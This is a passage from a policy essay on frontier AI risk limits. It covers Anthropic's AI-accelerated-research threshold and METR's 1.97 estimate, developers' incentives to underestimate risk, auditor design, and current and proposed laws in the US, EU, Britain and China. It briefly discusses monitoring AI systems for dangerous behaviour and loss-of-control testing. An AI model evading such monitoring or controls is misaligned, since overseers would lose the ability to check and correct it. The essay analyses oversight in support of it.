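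A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That judgment concerned a single model, so it is compatible with the next day's determination about the company's expected progress. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, which probably refers to the later determination.

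#### How close the estimates were

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, 2026, in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

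When the estimate is 1.97 and the threshold is 2, the decision rule matters more than the estimate. A company that acts only once its best estimate passes 2 can carry on, while one that must be 95% confident of being below 2 should have acted much earlier. After reading METR's public findings from October, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

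Anthropic's policy allows for some of this uncertainty by letting the company count a doubling in the pace of progress that it expects, as well as one it has observed. The company can therefore act before measurements confirm the doubling, which they do late because researchers have already done the work by the time a new model's scores come in. Cotra also points out that progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' labour, and roughly calculates that AI would have to speed up that labour four- to ninefold, perhaps more, to double the overall pace. A company that waits until the doubling is certain would by then depend heavily on AI for its research.

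But outsiders can't easily check a decision based on forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, according to Zinner, so readers who know what Anthropic decided can't judge whether it should have decided sooner.

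#### What Anthropic did next

Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems, and doing more security research and alignment tests. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down. Some headlines ran two of the restrictions together:

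- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for catching misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited the use of one model inside the company while it strengthened monitoring (Johnson, 2026, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).
- Separately, it postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to improve alignment and make the weights harder to steal (Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The first stage of training moved from November to January, as Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports.

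Amodei said the training delay was proactive, not a response to an incident. The release pause was due to weak protection against misuse, which is a different problem from automated research. It would therefore be wrong to say that the November threshold automatically triggered the pause.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after dozens of earlier transfers. It will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. At METR's latest rate, leading models' time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days and by 46% to 77% in 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait gives staff some time to examine a model but would hold back little progress.

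Anthropic may extend the training delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, so the company itself will judge when it has done enough, much as OpenAI did with Astra. The announcement seems to have had little or no immediate financial cost. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% afterward, though a single day's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a longer delay.

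### Moving a limit after reaching it

A company that raises its limit whenever a model reaches it has no effective limit. The temptation to raise it is greatest at that point, because the company has already paid for the model and can see what it would lose by holding it back. The British military similarly warns against changing criteria after failing to meet them.

Companies can fairly reply that many early thresholds were badly drawn, because people wrote them before they knew what the models would be like or which tests would be informative. If a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing, keeping it wastes effort on harmless models and may let dangerous ones through. Anthropic's quick biology tests, for example, stopped giving a clear result either way.

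Whether a revision is legitimate depends largely on whether it changes the risk limit. Suppose a trial shows that the hacking tasks in the blackout example are much easier than real attacks, and that a model scoring 60% gives attackers only as much help as experts had expected from one scoring 49%. The developer can raise its capability threshold to 60% and still allow at most 0.001 additional catastrophes a year. If it instead estimates 0.002 additional catastrophes a year and raises the limit to 0.003, it has accepted more risk.

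Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if the company has written down a limit on harm, and the frameworks described earlier don't include one. In February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its promise to keep risks below "acceptable levels", nobody could calculate how much more risk the new policy allowed.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also hard to judge. Anthropic lists 8 July as the effective date of the current version of its policy, which clarifies that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. The change did not keep the company below the threshold for long, although its timing looks convenient. Anthropic declared four months later that it had met the revised threshold, and the same version of the policy was still in force on 2 December.

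Even honest corrections can gradually weaken a set of limits. Suppose a company has ten capability thresholds, five too strict and five too loose. Its models reach the strict ones first, so staff study those, find the mistakes and raise the thresholds. Nobody has the same reason to examine the loose ones, and after a few years most of the remaining errors allow too much risk. To prevent this, the company could review every threshold on a fixed schedule, including those that no model is near.

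A company that revises a threshold could apply the old version to the model that reached it and the new version only to later models. A badly set threshold might then delay one release unnecessarily. If the mistake is so clear that waiting would be pointless, the company could publish its evidence for the change and the safeguards that the old version would have required.

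## Who sets the limit and who checks the evidence

A developer usually knows more than anyone else about what its model can do, but it has no special knowledge of how large a chance of catastrophe the public should accept. At present the same companies choose the limit, estimate the risk and earn money when a model passes.

### Who should choose the limit

Companies can act fastest because they see test results before anyone else and can change a threshold without a vote. But most of the people at risk are neither their customers nor their shareholders, and a stricter limit costs companies money. Even Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei's reason is that one careless company can endanger the public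 even if the others are careful.

Legislatures have the best claim to decide what the public should accept, because voters can remove their members. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) concluded in *Guardrails for growth* that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately make such decisions. But legislatures can be slow to act. In September, PBS News (2026) said in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* that the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

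A regulator can hire specialists, examine confidential evidence and revise a number without a new law. Aviation already divides the work this way, with a rule that states the standard in words and guidance from the regulator that gives the number. For AI, a legislature could set the highest acceptable yearly chance of a catastrophe and leave a regulator to translate it into capability thresholds, which need frequent revision.

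Regulators may come to depend on the companies for information, and their staff may hope to work there later. Few people have the necessary expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, lists 13 writers and five advisers. One of these 18 people now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the California agency that receives the companies' reports. This shows how hard it would be to staff a regulator with experts who have no ties to the industry, though it doesn't show that anyone was biased.

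An international body could represent everyone at risk, including people in countries without a frontier developer. But it would be the slowest of the four, because governments with conflicting interests would have to agree, and it would depend on those governments to enforce its decisions. A panel of stakeholders, which Schuett and colleagues' respondents preferred, could advise any of these bodies, but one of them would still need the legal authority to act on the panel's advice.

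### Why a binding limit rewards low estimates

When a limit can block a profitable release, a developer gains from resolving each uncertainty in its own favour. Nobody has to lie. In the blackout example, the model added 0.0026 catastrophes a year, and the limit was 0.001. Suppose the developer lowers five of its estimates by 15% each. Twelve attacks a year become 10.2, the 20% chance of getting into the office network becomes 17%, and so on. Some of these changes also lower the estimate for a world without the model, from 0.001 to 0.0007. The added risk is now

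0.0016 − 0.0007 = 0.0009

and the model passes. A reviewer would struggle to prove that any one of the five figures was wrong.

Shopping for a favourable assessor can have the same effect. Suppose a model's true risk is above the limit, but each honest assessor has a 20% chance of underestimating it by enough to let the model pass. A developer that hires five assessors independently and submits only the lowest estimate has a

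1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

chance of passing. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to register every assessment before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

A developer can also benefit from not investigating a danger, since the risk estimate then leaves it out. A regulator could remove this advantage by assigning each major risk a pessimistic default figure, which the developer could replace only by providing evidence for a different one.

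Fines are a weak deterrent to underestimating risk. Suppose an honest risk estimate would delay a release and cost the company $100 million. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so the company would save money by underestimating the risk even if it was certain to be fined. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales. But if there is only a 5% chance that anyone will prove the underestimate, the expected fine is at most $75 million, still less than the cost of the delay.

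### Outside assessors and separate estimates

An outside assessor has less reason to favour the developer, unless the developer chooses and pays the assessor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. In an experiment with the state's regulator, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

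An AI regulator could copy most of this by charging every developer a levy and assigning the assessors itself. Rechecking their work would be harder, because a second team can measure the smoke from a chimney or rerun a test of a model's hacking skills, but it can't measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

Another remedy is to have different people estimate each step of an attack without telling them the limit or the other estimates. The specialist who estimates break-ins to office networks would then not know whether an estimate of 17% or 20% would let the model pass. But the steps often depend on each other, as in the earlier example with a few highly skilled groups, so each specialist needs to know which attackers are likely to have completed the previous steps. Someone other than the developer also has to design the risk model, or the developer could leave out an inconvenient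 path to harm.

Assessors also need evidence that companies would rather not publish. Examples in the internal version of Anthropic's report led METR's reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. Amodei wants a law that gives embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" at every frontier company. They could then look for evidence that a company had left out of its report.

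Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this material secret, since it could help attackers or speed up a competitor's research. But if a company decides what the evaluators may publish, it can hide the evidence that matters most. A regulator could receive the full assessment and let the evaluators say publicly whether the redactions would change a reader's conclusion.

#### A regulator's own estimate

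A regulator that makes its own estimate doesn't have to rely on the developer's judgement, and it can use intelligence that the developer never sees. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should test the most advanced models partly because they have expertise and sensitive data.

The law must then specify what happens when the two estimates differ. Suppose the limit is 0.001 catastrophes a year, the regulator's estimate is 0.0016 and the developer's is 0.0006. If the rule uses the average, 0.0011, the model fails. But the developer could pass by lowering its estimate to 0.0003, which brings the average down to 0.00095, so averaging still rewards underestimating. Using the higher estimate removes that reward, because the model would fail at 0.0016 however low the developer's estimate was.

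Regulators have biases too. They may be too cautious, because the public may blame them for a disaster but will rarely notice the benefits of a model they blocked. A government that wants its country's companies to win may instead push for low risk estimates. If the regulator published each step of both estimates, outsiders could at least see where the two differed.

### The law in December 2026

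None of the four main laws on frontier AI sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

| Law | Level of acceptable risk | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that sign the code choose and justify their own | The AI Office; the public sees little | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | None; developers publish capability thresholds | The public sees frameworks and reports; the state also receives confidential summaries | No regulator approves releases |
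| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None; developers publish frameworks | The public sees frameworks; the state receives incident reports | No regulator approves releases |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | None; developers publish frameworks | As in New York, plus independent auditors from 2028 | No regulator approves releases |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission can order the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But a developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the Commission may have to act after people have started using it.

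The EU's code of practice lets developers choose the level of risk they accept, as long as they fix it in advance and justify their conclusion in a report on each model. The public may see little of these reports, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers have to publish summaries only if a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as much as is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

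A California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception would make the ban hard to enforce against the developer in the blackout example, whose five estimates were each only slightly optimistic.

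A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. The approach's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policies.

New York and Illinois adopted similar laws. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed the ban. The Act now relies on published frameworks and on developers reporting serious incidents within 72 hours.

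Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework may find that it complied fully, even if the limit it set was far too high. A year is also a long time between audits, because at METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that leading models can complete grows about tenfold in that time.

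### Proposals for new limits and powers

In early December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. The proposals differ in what they would let a government do, and most leave someone else to decide how much risk is acceptable.

#### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's draft bill

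In an essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes that developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally. Government agencies or organizations they license would then test the model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block the model's release, training or internal use if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

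This goes further than a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't affect their independence. Evaluators would have to report a catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No other federal agency could suspend the model.

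The draft allows the government to block a model only if the model could cause harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and the harm would exceed roughly the same severity threshold as in SB 53. As TechSpot describes it, this test again specifies no probability. A judge could decide that any chance of such harm is enough and block a model with a one-in-a-billion risk, or require the harm to be more likely than not and allow a model with a 40% risk. The judge would in effect set the limit in each case.

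#### Microsoft's graduated controls

Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies would still run their own tests and qualified outsiders would assess the results, but governments would keep authority over the requirements and the most consequential decisions. Microsoft also wants legislators to create emergency powers in advance. A regulator could begin by demanding more information or testing, then impose conditions on how people use a model. If the danger grew, the regulator could restrict a developer's access to computing power.

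The company also calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. Such a ban would work like the red lines in Schuett and colleagues' survey, which apply however good the safeguards are. The developer would gain nothing from overstating how well its safeguards work, though it could still gain from underestimating what the model can do. The main difficulty is that a ban would also block useful work. Software companies, for example, want models that can find unknown security flaws so that they can fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

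Microsoft is more definite about autonomous AI research, for which it wants limits that tighten as systems become more capable and independent. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much stricter law. TechSpot reports that it would ban superintelligence and imprison developers who ignore the rules for up to 20 years. President Trump has instead relied on a voluntary pact.

#### The British committee's ten gaps

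The House of Commons committee lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. Britain has no law specifically on the safety of frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation, but it isn't a regulator. It isn't guaranteed to see a model before release, and nobody is obliged to act if its assessment differs from the company's.

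The committee wants legal powers to access models and to restrict or halt their deployment. It also proposes considering a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty could cover dangers that a list of thresholds leaves out, but the courts would have to decide how much prevention was enough.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, discussed the subject with the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 30 November. Byrne (2026) writes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that Burnham's new principles adopted many of the committee's own. Burnham also quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

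### Whether the rules would favour established companies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggests that the companies may want rules that protect their market position and keep out new competitors.

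The concern that risk limits favor large, established companies is reasonable, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. A full safety assessment that costs $20 million would take 0.04% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. A cap on the industry's total risk could be worse for newcomers, because existing models might already account for most of the risk it allows.

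Lawmakers can reduce the burden by exempting small companies. New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the main duties in California's law apply only to companies above the same level. But a small company can also release a dangerous model. An exemption based on tested capability would match the danger more closely, and a government could pay for the tests so that the cost didn't keep small companies out.

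Large companies can also benefit from rules that are too weak. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Noah (2026) supports regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* but argues against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. A legislature can take this advice and still adopt some measures the companies support. Mandatory outside testing, for instance, could reduce the risk whatever the companies' motives, if they don't choose the testers or write the tests.

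### Developers in other countries

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each add 1 in 10,000 to the world's yearly chance of a catastrophe, and three of them are American. If the United States made its developers cut their risk by 90%, the total would fall from 5 in 10,000 to 2.3 in 10,000. Even if it shut down all three, the other two would still add 2 in 10,000, so no country acting alone could keep the total at 1 in 10,000.

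Britain has even less influence. The Commons committee points out that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control once released.

A large market can influence foreign developers to some extent. CSET thinks companies are unlikely to train separate models for different countries to avoid the EU's rules, because training is expensive. European requirements could therefore make models safer elsewhere too. But a developer might release a model in Europe late or not at all, and the EU has much less control over a model that a foreign company uses only internally.

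A Chinese national standards committee released version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. It covers some of the same dangers as Western frameworks, including loss of control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. The framework is guidance and doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

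Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more specific framework in July 2025. It uses "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warning signs, much like the capability thresholds of Western companies. The two countries could therefore discuss common definitions and tests, although neither has a numerical risk limit the other could adopt.

To address the fear that China would overtake a more cautious United States, Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with export controls on chips, tighter limits on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection of model weights. This could give American developers time to work more carefully, but it could also make China less willing to cooperate on a shared limit. Amodei still wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety, and praises the White House for steps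 to establish a hotline for reporting incidents.

Microsoft proposes that governments agree on compatible tests and recognise each other's assessments when the methods are equivalent. The Commons committee is more ambitious and has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Countries could share incident reports without revealing how their models work. But to enforce a common limit on risk, they would have to let foreign inspectors examine their most advanced models, including those they use for defence.
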